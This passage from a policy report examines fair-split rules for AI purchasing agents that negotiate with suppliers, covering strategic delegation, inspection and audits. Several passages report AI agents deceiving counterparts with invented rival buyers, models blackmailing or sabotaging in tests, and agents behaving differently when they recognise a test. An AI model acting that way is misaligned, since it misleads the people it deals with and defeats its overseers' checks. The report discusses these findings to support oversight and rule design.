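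The form of the punishment matters more here than on the bridge. The car loses time when it blocks someone, so it has no reason to punish the innocent. But if the agent punished a supplier by paying a lower price next time, the retailer would profit from every punishment and might start punishing suppliers who had done nothing wrong. A smaller order costs both sides money, which removes that incentive. The threat of a smaller order won't deter a supplier who expects to sell to the retailer only once, so for single contracts the agent needs a firm limit or the acceptance schedule described earlier.

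Agents can also earn cooperation without being as generous as possible. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people could exchange messages with a partner before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Some AI partners aimed to help the person, some pursued only their own interest, and some balanced their own interest with the common one but slightly favored their own. The last kind, which the researchers called fair, overcame the machine penalty. An agent that openly pursues its own interest may seem more like an ordinary partner, and people may therefore feel they ought to treat it properly.

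Talking may explain part of that result. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. A single chat before the first round raised cooperation with the model from 49% to 84%, and people who could chat cooperated with the model as much as with another person. People mostly kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. The retailer's agent could therefore start by asking a supplier to agree on what each side will do, such as a price of 50 in return for reserved stock.

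That study also found that people tended to cooperate with the model whatever it did, whereas with another person they tended to cooperate only as long as their partner did. A supplier would be easy to exploit if, after talking to a friendly agent and agreeing to a fair deal, they stopped checking whether the agent kept to it. The agent's promises would have to be part of the contract, so that the supplier has some protection even without watching for a breach.

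Exploitation may also be less common than the Trust game suggests. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people expected their partner to cooperate but defected anyway in only about 10% to 20% of prisoner's dilemma decisions. On the same measure, Karpus and colleagues found rates of 17% with a human partner and 24% with an AI in the prisoner's dilemma, so the two studies disagree less than their titles imply. The gap between human and AI partners was much larger in the Trust game, where people already knew that their partner had cooperated and they could take the money without risk.

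An accommodating agent should therefore avoid putting suppliers in that position. It can concede in stages, making each concession only if the supplier does something in return, such as confirming a delivery date or accepting a longer contract. It also shouldn't reveal the most it is willing to give, although a determined counterpart may trick some AI agents into disclosing it. Suppliers in real difficulty may have nothing to offer in return, so the agent needs a minimum offer for them that doesn't depend on what they ask for or how well they bargain.

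## Why developers may drop the rule, and when they would not

The retailer chooses the purchasing agent and keeps what the agent wins, while the suppliers have no say. A developer whose agent protects suppliers may therefore lose customers to one whose agent brings in 60 units per contract instead of 50. The strength of this pressure depends largely on how suppliers respond to tougher demands.

A retailer can also end up with a tougher agent without looking for one. Anthropic's Project Deal found that stronger models got their owners better prices. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the company that made the model also mattered. When leading models from different companies bargained, swapping the buyer's model with the seller's moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's model got 67% of the surplus as the buyer. A retailer that tried several agents and kept the most profitable might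 reject the fair one without knowing it.

### Why a principal may want an agent with different goals

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone with different goals to change how others behave. In Schelling's example, a driver who threatens to sue after a car accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out its threats to protect its reputation in later cases. The retailer could benefit in the same way from an agent built to walk away from an equal split, even though the retailer itself would prefer 50 units to nothing.

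*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies this idea in competing firms. Each owner wants only profit but can pay a manager based on both profit and sales. When firms compete over how much to produce, owners do best to reward sales. The manager then produces more, and the rival's manager responds by producing less. This works only if the rival's manager knows about the incentive or learns of it from experience.

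Users can have a similar reason to mislead their own AI agents. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider agents that learn from repeated play until no single fixed action would have done noticeably better. In one example, converted here into dollars, two firms make the same product at a cost of $3 a unit. The market price is $6 minus one cent for every unit the two firms produce. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs, and the agents then choose quantities.

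| Cost reported to each agent | Units produced | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 and $3.00 (both true) | 100 and 100 | $4.00 | $100 and $100 |
| $2.25 and $3.00 | 150 and 75 | $3.75 | $112.50 and $56.25 |
| $2.40 and $2.40 | 120 and 120 | $3.60 | $72 and $72 |

The first firm gains by understating its costs, because its agent produces more and the other agent cuts back. The second firm has the same incentive, so both end up in the bottom row, where neither can gain by changing its report alone and both earn 28% less than if both had reported honestly. Fershtman and Judd's formula gives the same result for human managers. Each owner weights profit at 80% and sales at 20%, so the manager acts as if a unit cost $2.40.

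A retailer can trick its own fixed-split agent by giving it a false figure for the most the retailer will pay. The retailer then gets 60 of the 100 units, as in the earlier example of a misreported limit. The developer wouldn't have removed the rule, and an inspector who tested the software would find nothing wrong.

Strategic delegation doesn't always favor toughness. When firms compete on price, Fershtman and Judd found that owners do best to discourage sales, because a manager who charges more encourages the rival to charge more too. Kolumbus and Nisan found some games in which both users gain when both misreport, and others in which they get the same outcome as if they had reported honestly. A tough agent helps the retailer if suppliers give in, but hurts it if they walk away.

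People don't always delegate as the theory predicts, either. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) reports an experiment in which owners could pay managers for profit alone or add a sales bonus. In theory, owners should add the bonus, but they rarely did. They were right not to, because managers with different contracts didn't respond to each other as the theory assumes.

In the ultimatum game, however, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, even though the delegate didn't commit them to anything. Responders got less when they used a delegate whom the proposer couldn't observe, because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers. A small supplier that quietly hands its negotiations to an agent could therefore receive lower offers.

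### Two thresholds for a fair convention

A calculation with the Nash demand game shows roughly when toughness is an advantage. Demands are again out of 10, and the fallbacks are zero. The unequal convention gives the supplier a low share, L, and the agent a high share, H = 10 − L.

Suppose a share f of agents demands 5 and the rest demand H. A supplier who can't tell them apart earns 5f on average by holding at 5, and L for certain by yielding. Holding is better only if f is greater than L/5.

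An agent that demands 5 gets it from every supplier, while one that demands H gets it only from suppliers who yield. Switching to H therefore earns more only if the share of suppliers who yield is greater than 5/H.

| Unequal split (agent–supplier) | Suppliers do better to hold if this share of agents demands 5 | An agent gains by switching if this share of suppliers yields |
|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | More than 80% | More than 83% |
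| 7–3 | More than 60% | More than 71% |
| 8–2 | More than 40% | More than 63% |
| 9–1 | More than 20% | More than 56% |

If every agent demands 5 and every supplier rejects higher demands, the first agent to demand 6 gets nothing, so its developer has no reason to drop the rule and no regulator has to intervene. But once more than 20% of agents demand 6, suppliers do better by accepting. Once more than 83% of suppliers accept, the remaining agents do better by demanding 6 too.

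The first agents to switch lose money, so they need some outside pressure to do it. A retailer large enough to move the market alone could provide it. Suppose the retailer makes 25% of all purchases and switches to demanding 6. Holding then earns suppliers only 3.75 on average, so they do better to accept 4. The retailer loses 5 units on each contract that a supplier refuses and gains 1 on each later contract in which the supplier yields, so it gains overall if there are more than five such contracts for every refusal. The same retailer couldn't impose a 9–1 split, because suppliers would still earn 3.75 by holding and only 1 by yielding.

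Cautious suppliers yield sooner. If their utility is the square root of what they receive, as in the earlier example, 89% of agents have to demand 5 before holding out for 5 is better than accepting 4, and 45% have to do so before it is better than accepting 1.

Generosity can also weaken suppliers' resistance. If fixed-split agents give 50 units even to suppliers who ask for only 40, as recommended earlier, a supplier who asks for 40 still gets 50 from them and gets 40 from the others. Once any agent demands 60, asking for 40 is therefore better for the supplier than holding out for 50. The practice is still worth keeping, but a regulator who encourages it can't rely on suppliers to punish agents that break the rule.

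### Labels, predictions and reputations

If every fair agent carries a reliable label, suppliers can safely ask those agents for 5, even if most agents in the market demand 6. But suppliers can also tell from the labels which agents will demand 6, and a supplier with no other customer will yield to them. Schelling describes a similar case where only some people belong to a group that treats "cross my heart" as binding. If everyone knows who belongs, only members can make a final offer.

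A label therefore protects suppliers only if they can sell elsewhere. If a supplier who refuses an offer has a chance p of selling to a fair buyer instead, refusing is worth 5p on average. The supplier does better on average by refusing an offer of 4 if p is above 80%, and by refusing an offer of 1 if p is above 20%.

An agent that knows which suppliers will yield can gain by demanding more than 5 even if fewer than 83% would yield, because it can demand 6 from those suppliers and 5 from everyone else. Its predictions don't have to be perfect. If 30% of suppliers would yield, demanding 6 from those the agent picks out earns more than demanding 5 from everyone, as long as the agent classifies at least about 92% of suppliers correctly. For a demand of 9, about 75% is enough. The agent might be able to predict who will yield from past concessions or a request for early payment. Suppliers who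 yield could therefore lose out even if most others hold firm, so a fair-split rule should require the agent to make the same demand of similar suppliers.

When the same parties meet repeatedly, a supplier also has to consider its reputation with the agent. If it refuses an offer of 4, it loses 4 units now. If the agent then returns to demanding 5, the supplier gains 1 unit on each later contract and is ahead after five. At three contracts a year, that takes almost two years, and a small workshop may not be able to wait that long. A supplier who refuses an offer of 1 would be ahead after one later contract.

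The retailer also has a reputation. If it is known for demanding 6, suppliers without alternatives will yield and others will leave. Schelling points out that a bargainer can stake its reputation on a demand only if others can see both the demand and the final terms. Publishing past contracts, suggested earlier to help suppliers, would therefore also make the retailer's refusals more credible.

### What firms have chosen so far

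Large companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use negotiating agents, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Most others are still considering them. In a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders reported by Zycus, which sells purchasing software, 82% were open to having AI agents negotiate purchases for them and 6% already used them this way.

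These buyers mainly want to save money. According to ORO Labs' *AI Rising 2026*, 75% of chief procurement officers rank cost savings first. In a survey by the software company Keelvar, covered in City AM's *Procurement Teams Using AI Are 3x More Resilient to Market Shocks*, only half the respondents put savings among their top three priorities. ORO Labs and Keelvar both sell to these buyers, and their figures don't show whether a buyer would reject an agent because it splits the surplus equally.

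Sellers of negotiating agents advertise how much their agents take. Pactum, which makes the agent that Walmart uses with its suppliers, published *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* to celebrate first place for "Most Value Claimed" in the MIT negotiation competition described earlier.

Some of the savings come from contracts that nobody used to negotiate. In an interview reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, who runs the agent maker Lio, says that large companies don't have enough staff to haggle over purchases below $50,000, so even an imperfect agent is better than not negotiating. Suppliers who used to get their asking price would lose money, but the retailer might accept a fair-split rule more readily here, because it would give up only part of a saving it had never made.

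Keil also says that nobody starts with a fully autonomous agent. Lio's customers first approve the agent's proposals in each round, then gradually let it handle larger contracts alone. Control seems to matter to individual users too, since people in Zhu and colleagues' trading experiment preferred an advisor to a delegate, even though the delegate earned them more. A developer could therefore compete on how much control it gives users, rather than on the agent's share of the surplus.

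The MIT competition suggests that ruthlessness is often a poor strategy anyway. According to Católica Lisbon, an agent called "Be Aggressive and Relentless" captured the least value, partly because the other side often walked away. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analyzed about 120,000 of the negotiations and found that warm agents reached more deals but claimed less in each. The second threshold describes the same trade-off, since an agent that takes 60 instead of 50 has to close more than five deals in six to come out ahead.

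The agents in that competition bargained mainly with other AI agents, which could walk away without losing a livelihood. Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly. Many small suppliers are in this position with a large retailer, so ruthlessness might work better on them.

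A principal can also push an agent to bargain harder after buying it. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, with and without a simulated user whom one agent could consult. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They also misled or improperly pressured the other side about twice as often, for example by threatening to turn to other buyers who didn't exist.

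When the user sent only neutral stock replies, the extra earnings disappeared but the misconduct continued. Across the experiment, misconduct was unrelated to earnings. A developer could probably train the misconduct out of an agent without making it less profitable, so competition gives developers little reason to tolerate it. An inspector should still test agents with a user present, because an agent that behaves well alone may misbehave when its user takes part.

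Delegation may make some principals fairer. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they used a programmed agent. Programming an agent in advance seems to commit people to a plan and keep them from reacting emotionally to the other side. A manager who sets the retailer's policy in January might therefore choose a more equal split than one arguing with a supplier.

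### Which rule is most tempting to drop

Suppose the retailer could replace any of the three rules without penalty. The table uses the 100-unit contract and assumes the accommodating agent had been giving suppliers 60.

| Rule | Change | What the retailer stands to gain or lose | When the change pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | Demand 60 instead of 50 | Gains 10 if the supplier yields, loses 50 if not | More than 83% of suppliers accept 40 |
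| Revision cap | Test a demand of 60 for a week | Gains 10 per contract for a year if it works, loses 50 per contract for a week if not | The test has more than about a 9% chance of success |
| Accommodating agent | Demand 50 instead of 40 | Gains 10 if the supplier yields, loses 40 if not | More than 80% of suppliers accept 50 |

The percentages for the fixed split and the accommodating agent are similar, but suppliers will accept an equal split much more readily than 40 percent. Accommodation is therefore easier to abandon than the fixed split, unless suppliers have become used to getting 60 percent. Waymo made its driverless cars less accommodating, although it gave traffic flow, not exploitation, as a reason.

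A retailer is tempted to drop a revision cap even when most suppliers refuse to concede, because a short test risks little and might succeed. But in a market where the slower side does better, the retailer would be happy to keep the cap, and a regulator should be suspicious of its support for the rule.

### Making the rule worth keeping

A common standard removes the disadvantage of being the only fair buyer. It has to cover enough of the market, but not all of it. If agents that make 70% of purchases follow a voluntary standard and the rest don't, a supplier who holds out for 50 earns 35 on average. That makes a 70–30 split worth resisting, but not a 60–40 split. Coverage should be measured in contracts, since one large retailer outside the standard could matter more than dozens of small firms inside it. A public body should write the standard, because an agreement among competing retailers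 about what to pay suppliers could break competition law.

A dominant developer could have the same effect as a standard. If its agents make 90% of purchases and all demand 50, suppliers lose little by refusing larger demands from its competitors' agents, which then gain nothing by demanding 60. But that developer could end the fair convention with a single software update.

Liability works if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. An agent that demands 60 from suppliers who yield brings in an extra 10 units per contract. If inspectors examine one contract in 50, the penalty has to be more than 500 units per violation, or five times the contract's whole surplus. Both the developer and the retailer have to be liable, because the retailer can get around the rule by giving the agent false figures.

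Developers could also face claims from their own customers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law, requires an agent to act loyally for its principal's benefit and within the authority it has been given. Whatever courts decide about software, a developer that secretly made its agent concede to suppliers would risk a dispute. It should tell the retailer about the rule before the sale, even if it loses some customers as a result.

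Some retailers may want a fair agent because replacing suppliers is expensive. If replacing a supplier costs 200 units and a demand of 60 makes each supplier 5 percentage points more likely to quit, the demand adds an expected cost of 10 units per contract, which cancels the 10 units it gains. This argument is strongest for specialized parts and weakest for goods that many workshops can make, where suppliers also have the least bargaining power.

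A marketplace where agents bargain could set its own rules. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of agent as a game played before the bargaining. In one example, a market-price tool helps one side claim more of the surplus. Banning it raises the two sides' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. All of the gain goes to the side without the tool, and the other side's payoff falls slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85. A marketplace might also ban tools that predict which suppliers will give in, but the retailers who pay for those tools would probably object.

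Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from bargaining between 13 older language models to calculate which models two self-interested users would choose. Restricting both users to a selection of Google's models raised their combined gain by 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for users who followed the advice, raised it by 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original combined gain. These calculations maximize the combined gain, so a marketplace that wants to protect suppliers would have to aim explicitly for a fairer division.

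They acknowledge the objection that markets may correct themselves and that intervention can discourage useful experiments. Based on the two thresholds, that objection seems right when suppliers hold firm and agents can't single out the weak ones, because tough agents then lose deals and developers have little reason to build them. If most suppliers have already yielded, competition rewards tough agents instead.

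A marketplace could help suppliers hold firm by insuring them. Madmon and Tennenholtz cite a proof that promising payments can steer people toward an outcome that is already stable, without anyone having to pay. Suppose the marketplace promises 40 units to any supplier who asks for 50 and loses the contract because the agent demanded 60. Holding firm then earns the supplier 50 with fair agents and 40 with the others, so it is never worse than yielding. If suppliers hold firm, no agent gains by demanding 60, and the marketplace pays nothing. In practice, the marketplace would have to pay for some mistakes and would need a record of both sides' demands to stop suppliers from claiming for contracts they lost for other reasons.

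## Writing a rule that can be built in and checked

The retailer can write a rule into the agent's instructions, train the model to follow it, or have a separate program check every offer before the supplier sees it. The choice affects how often the agent breaks the rule and how easily an inspector can tell when it does.

### Prompt, training or separate code

The easiest way to add a rule is to put it in the agent's instructions. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tests AI agents that buy and sell consumer goods, gives the buyer a maximum budget and instructs it three times not to exceed it. But the model still chooses every offer, and nothing stops it from going over the budget. A fair-split instruction would also conflict with the instruction to get the best price, and the retailer could delete it in seconds. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect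 on prices, so instructions to bargain fairly might also have little effect.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, records how often agents break their limits. An offer counts as a critical violation if it falls outside the permitted price range or is worse than the agent's own limit. A buyer's agent that lowers its earlier offer commits a lesser violation. A regulator could use counts like these to compare agents, but an agent with a good score could still commit violations.

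Training changes the model itself, so the rule no longer depends on an instruction that someone could delete. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a project that trained language models on synthetic negotiations and made them fairer and more likely to reach agreement. However, a model may behave well only in situations like those in its training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with older Claude models. In their tests, a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Yet training on situations so close to the test did not reduce misconduct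 in separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on an older version of the audits.

Those tests concerned serious misconduct, not haggling, but a purchasing agent could have the same weakness. If its developer trained it on the regulator's test contracts, the agent might split those equally and still demand 60 in real ones. The regulator should therefore keep its test contracts secret and change them often. The developer should also teach the agent the reasons for a fair split, as well as examples of one.

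Knowing which examples a developer used isn't enough to predict what the model learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which description of good behavior they had been trained on beforehand. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An inspector who reads an agent's written reasoning may therefore not learn why it demanded 60.

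Separate code avoids these problems for anything the designer can express as a number. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which fixed code sets every price and a language model only writes the messages. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tests a similar buyer, whose offers rise in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget. With a budget of 300 and six offers, it would offer 150, 180, 210, 240, 270 and 300. An inspector can recompute these offers, but a seller can too, and would wait for the 300. A fixed-split agent is less exposed because it offers 50 units at once and makes no later concessions.

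In *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, Singh (2026) argues that constraints should apply while the system runs, because rules in prompts guarantee nothing and training is unreliable. Singh's system is a neutral adviser that recommends an outcome to both sides. It refines a rough proposal in many small steps, using a formula at each step to push the proposal toward three goals. Both sides should do better than their fallbacks, each should get at least a proportional share, and their gains should differ by no more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gains add up to 100 units, the last goal permits a split as uneven as 57.5 to 42.5.

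At least 99.7% of the recommendations left both sides better off than their fallbacks, and the total value was at most 3% below that of the Nash solution. Real contracts could fail more often, because the system recommends only a pair of gains. Someone then has to divide the actual items to match those gains, which can leave one side below its fallback. Singh found this problem negligible, but only with fallbacks of zero, which are the easiest to beat. In the earlier example, the supplier's fallback was 10 and the retailer's was 60.

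A simple purchase doesn't need anything so elaborate. The model can chat with the supplier while a separate program fills in the offer form, calculates the supplier's share and blocks any offer that gives the supplier less than the minimum. The retailer should state that only the form is binding, so nothing the model writes in the chat can change the terms. But the program can't detect whether the chat misleads the supplier, so the developer still has to train the model to be honest.

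### What an inspector would check

An instruction to treat suppliers fairly is too vague for an inspector to test, so each rule needs a statement that the evidence could prove false. The numbers in the table are examples.

| Rule | Statement to check | Evidence | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | Every supplier gets at least 45% of the surplus after fees and payment terms | All offers, the final contract, and estimates of both sides' limits | Recover the money through fees or delivery terms, or inflate costs |
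| Revision cap | The agent demands the same share all year, whatever other suppliers have accepted | Version records and tests of how the agent responds to new information | Swap the model, or install a strategy that already adapts |
| Accommodating agent | Protected suppliers get at least 50 units, and at least 5 more than others with the same contract | Paired tests with human and machine counterparts | Treat the others worse, so that ordinary terms look generous |

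Fees and late payment can undo a fixed split. Suppose again that the supplier's limit is 200 and the retailer's is 300, and an equal split sets the price at 250. The retailer then charges the supplier 8 for shelf space and pays two months late. If the supplier borrows at 2% a month, the delay costs it 10, and after the fee it keeps 32 of its 50 units. If the retailer borrows at 0.5% a month, it gains 2.5 from the delay and 8 from the fee, for a total of 60.5. The remaining 7.5 of the original 100 units is lost to extra borrowing costs, but the recorded price still shows an equal split.

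The inspector should convert fees, payment dates, returns and delivery terms into money and apply the rule to the whole contract. Inflated costs are harder to catch. A retailer could buy warehousing from its own subsidiary at twice the market price, making every product seem worth less to the retailer. The inspector can treat the whole group as one company and compare the limit the retailer gave its agent with the figures in its internal budgets.

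A random sample of contracts is enough to find common violations. If 5% of contracts break the rule, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The inspector should choose the sample after the parties have signed, so that the retailer can't prepare those contracts specially.

For a revision cap, the retailer can record a digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its code. Changing any of these changes the fingerprint, so the inspector can tell if someone has swapped the model. If the retailer rents the model from a developer, the developer has to provide the fingerprint, because the developer could replace the model without changing the product's name.

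The fingerprint won't reveal a strategy that adapts, such as one installed in January that demands 60 whenever three of the last ten suppliers accepted 40. To detect this, the inspector can give the agent the same supplier's file twice, once with a history of suppliers who accepted 40 and once with a history of suppliers who refused it. The agent should demand the same share both times. If the cost of steel changes, the price may change too, but the agent should still divide the surplus the same way.

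Language models give varying answers, so one pair of runs proves little. If the agent's demands have a standard deviation of 5 units, the inspector needs about 100 runs with each history for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 units. An agent may also recognize a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic studied this problem in Claude Sonnet, and Nanda (2025) discusses it in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The inspector should therefore compare the test results with real contracts.

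A human and an AI should both test an accommodating agent, bargaining over the same contract with the same costs and fallbacks, and following the same script of offers. Otherwise, a difference in the results might reflect the testers' skill. The inspector should also compare the offers made along the way, because similar totals came from very different styles of bargaining in Qian and colleagues' trading game.

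A rule that only requires people to get more than machines is easy to satisfy. A retailer that used to give everyone 50 could cut machines to 40 and present the 50 it still gives people as a concession. The statement in the table therefore includes a minimum as well as a difference.

### What regret audits could reveal

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing pricing software using records of its real decisions. They argue that a neural network's source code reveals little about how it will behave, and that simulated tests can cover only a small part of what it will encounter. They also warn, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, that a firm might hide bad behavior from the tests.

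Hartline and colleagues' audit measures regret, which is how much more a firm could have earned by charging different prices. For each price the software used, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more on the same occasions. If no change would have earned much more, the software was close to its best reply, which they treat as evidence against collusion. The firm has to log each price, how much it sold, and the probabilities the software used to choose among prices. It doesn't have to reveal its code, and it can pass the audit no matter what its rivals do.

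An adapted version could expose retailers whose agents hold down prices together. Suppose each supplier's goods are worth 100 units more to either of two retailers than they cost to make, and both retailers leave the supplier 20 of those units. The retailers split 100 suppliers equally, so each gains 80 units on each of 50 contracts, or 4,000 in total. If suppliers go to whichever retailer offers more, a retailer that offered 21 would win all 100 contracts and gain 7,900. An agent that kept offering 20 would therefore have high regret, and the auditor could investigate why it never outbid its rival.

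The audit wouldn't protect suppliers who have learned to give in. If every supplier accepts 40, an agent that demands 60 is making its best reply, so it shows no regret and would pass. An agent that demands a fair split of 50 gives up 10 units on each contract and would fail.

A regulator could still use regret to check whether a fixed-split agent follows its rule. If suppliers would accept 40 and the agent gives them 50, its regret should be about 10 units per contract. If that regret disappears, either the suppliers have started to hold out for more or the agent has started taking more.

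The auditor also needs to know what other offers would have earned. The original audit requires the software to try every price occasionally, which for a purchasing agent could mean testing demands of 60 or 70 on real suppliers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices the software never tried. An agent that always demanded 50 would then appear to have given up the largest gain consistent with its records, so the auditor could no longer learn much about its suppliers from its regret.

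The 2025 paper also describes how overpriced goods can pass. The auditor doesn't know a seller's costs, so the seller passes if its prices would make sense for any plausible cost. In one simulation, two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 used learning software for a million rounds and usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail only if the auditor could rule out the higher cost.

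A retailer's agent could pass the regret audit in the same way if the retailer could plausibly value the goods at less than it really does. The audit therefore needs the same check on the retailer's limit as the fixed-split rule does.

It also needs far more data than most purchasing produces. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the number of decisions needed to guarantee a reliable result grows with the square of kP/(ar), where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, a the smallest probability of trying any price, and r the regret the auditor tolerates. With ten prices up to 100 units, a 1% chance of trying each and a tolerated regret of 5, that square is 400 million. The figure is rough because the formula leaves out a constant and a smaller factor, and fewer may be enough in practice. But ten thousand purchasing contracts would probably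 be too few.

Some coordinated buyers might escape detection even with enough data. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidders who coordinate while each one's own bids look like those of an honest but erratic bidder. A regret audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders would also pass these. Five of them could take between 4.6% and 10.6% of sellers' revenue, depending on how the researchers measured ordinary noise. An auditor would have to compare retailers' records with one another to catch this, instead of auditing each retailer alone.

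### Telling who is on the other side

An accommodating agent needs a rule for whom to accommodate. If it makes concessions only to people who type their own messages, a workshop that bargains through an AI agent gets none, while a large manufacturer can get them by paying a clerk to copy its agent's messages into the chat. If people get 60 units per contract and machines get 50, using the clerk gains the manufacturer 10,000 units over a thousand contracts.

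Better detection wouldn't solve this, because the clerk really is a person. A digital credential that proves its holder is human could stop a firm from inventing a thousand suppliers, but it couldn't stop the firm from sending its sales director, who is also a person.

The retailer should instead base the concession on the principal. It already knows which company it will pay, so it can check that company's registration, staff and turnover. A small firm then keeps its protection whether the owner bargains in person or uses an agent. The agent should carry the firm's signed authorization, so that nobody can falsely claim to represent it.

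A large firm might try to qualify by selling through small subsidiaries. The European Union's definition of a small business prevents this by counting the staff and turnover of linked companies together, and a rule for bargaining agents could do the same.

Private individuals have no company registration, so a marketplace could verify a person's identity once and confirm to each agent only that the account belongs to an individual. It could limit each person to one account and investigate accounts that trade in commercial quantities. Some mistakes would remain, and the agent should resolve doubtful cases in the supplier's favor, since 10 units matter more to a workshop than to a large retailer.

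### What happened when governments fixed the shares

Governments have already limited how much some digital platforms can take from the people who sell through them. During the pandemic, many American cities capped the commission that food-delivery platforms could charge restaurants, often at 15% of each order. Independent restaurants had been paying as much as 30%.

*Regulating Powerful Platforms*, by Zhuoxin Li and Gang Wang, compares cities with and without commission caps on delivery platforms. Independent restaurants, which the caps were supposed to help, lost orders and revenue in cities with caps, while chain restaurants gained. The platforms recommended independent restaurants less often and raised customers' delivery fees. Chains had usually negotiated lower commissions already, so the caps mainly reduced what platforms could earn from independents.

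Platforms also found other ways to recover the money. After Chicago capped commissions, DoorDash added a $1.50 "Chicago Fee" to customers' orders. New York City later loosened its cap to let platforms charge restaurants up to 20% more for optional services.

The retailer could respond to a fair-split rule in the same way. If the rule covers only small suppliers, the agent earns 50 units from each of them and perhaps 60 from a larger supplier, so it has a reason to move its orders to larger suppliers. Every contract would comply with the rule, but small suppliers would get fewer contracts. An inspector should therefore track how much the retailer buys from small suppliers as well as what it pays them.

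India's fare-split guidelines for ride-hailing have a different problem, which is that the states decide whether and how to adopt them. In 2020, the central government recommended that drivers receive at least 80% of the fare. Its 2025 guidelines kept that figure for drivers who use their own vehicles and set a minimum of 60% for those who use vehicles supplied through the platform.

In 2025, Uber introduced a different arrangement for autorickshaws, in which drivers pay a fixed fee and keep the whole fare. Ola extended the same arrangement across its services. The platforms had tax and competitive reasons for this, so they weren't necessarily trying to avoid the 80% rule. But a fixed fee can take more than a fifth of a driver's income. If the fee is 100 rupees a day, a driver who collects 2,000 rupees gives up 5%, while one who collects 400 gives up 25%. A retailer could likewise split each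 contract equally and then charge suppliers an annual membership fee, so an inspector should add up all payments over the year.

A guaranteed share also doesn't ensure a good income. A driver who gets 80% of a 200-rupee fare earns 160 rupees, while one who gets 75% of a 240-rupee fare earns 180. India's 2025 guidelines also limit how far platforms can cut fares below the state's base fare. Similarly, a fixed split of the surplus doesn't ensure a good income for a supplier whose fallback is poor.

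### Which laws reach a bargaining agent

As of late 2026, the laws below cover some of a bargaining agent's conduct, but none requires it to split the surplus fairly. The last column applies to an agent that buys from suppliers, not one that sells to shoppers.

| Law | What it covers | Does it reach the retailer's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | Harmful manipulation and exploitation of certain vulnerabilities | Only if the agent does more than bargain hard |
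| EU AI Act, disclosure rule | AI systems that interact with people | Yes, but it requires only disclosure |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (planned) | Unfair online practices toward consumers | Probably not |
| New York's pricing disclosure law | Prices that software sets for consumers using their personal data | No |
| California's law on shared pricing algorithms | Software that several firms use and that draws on competitors' data | Possibly, if rival retailers use the same agent |
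| EU directive on unfair trading practices | Large buyers' treatment of smaller food suppliers | Yes, when it buys food |

The EU AI Act's manipulation ban, in effect since February 2025, covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An agent can honestly hold out for 60 without breaking the ban. Inventing rival offers comes closer to a violation, but a regulator would still have to show that the harm was significant.

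The Act also bans AI systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. This ban might cover an agent that picks out suppliers who can't afford to wait for payment. But it protects people, and many suppliers are companies. A sole trader in severe hardship would have a stronger case than a firm that is short of cash.

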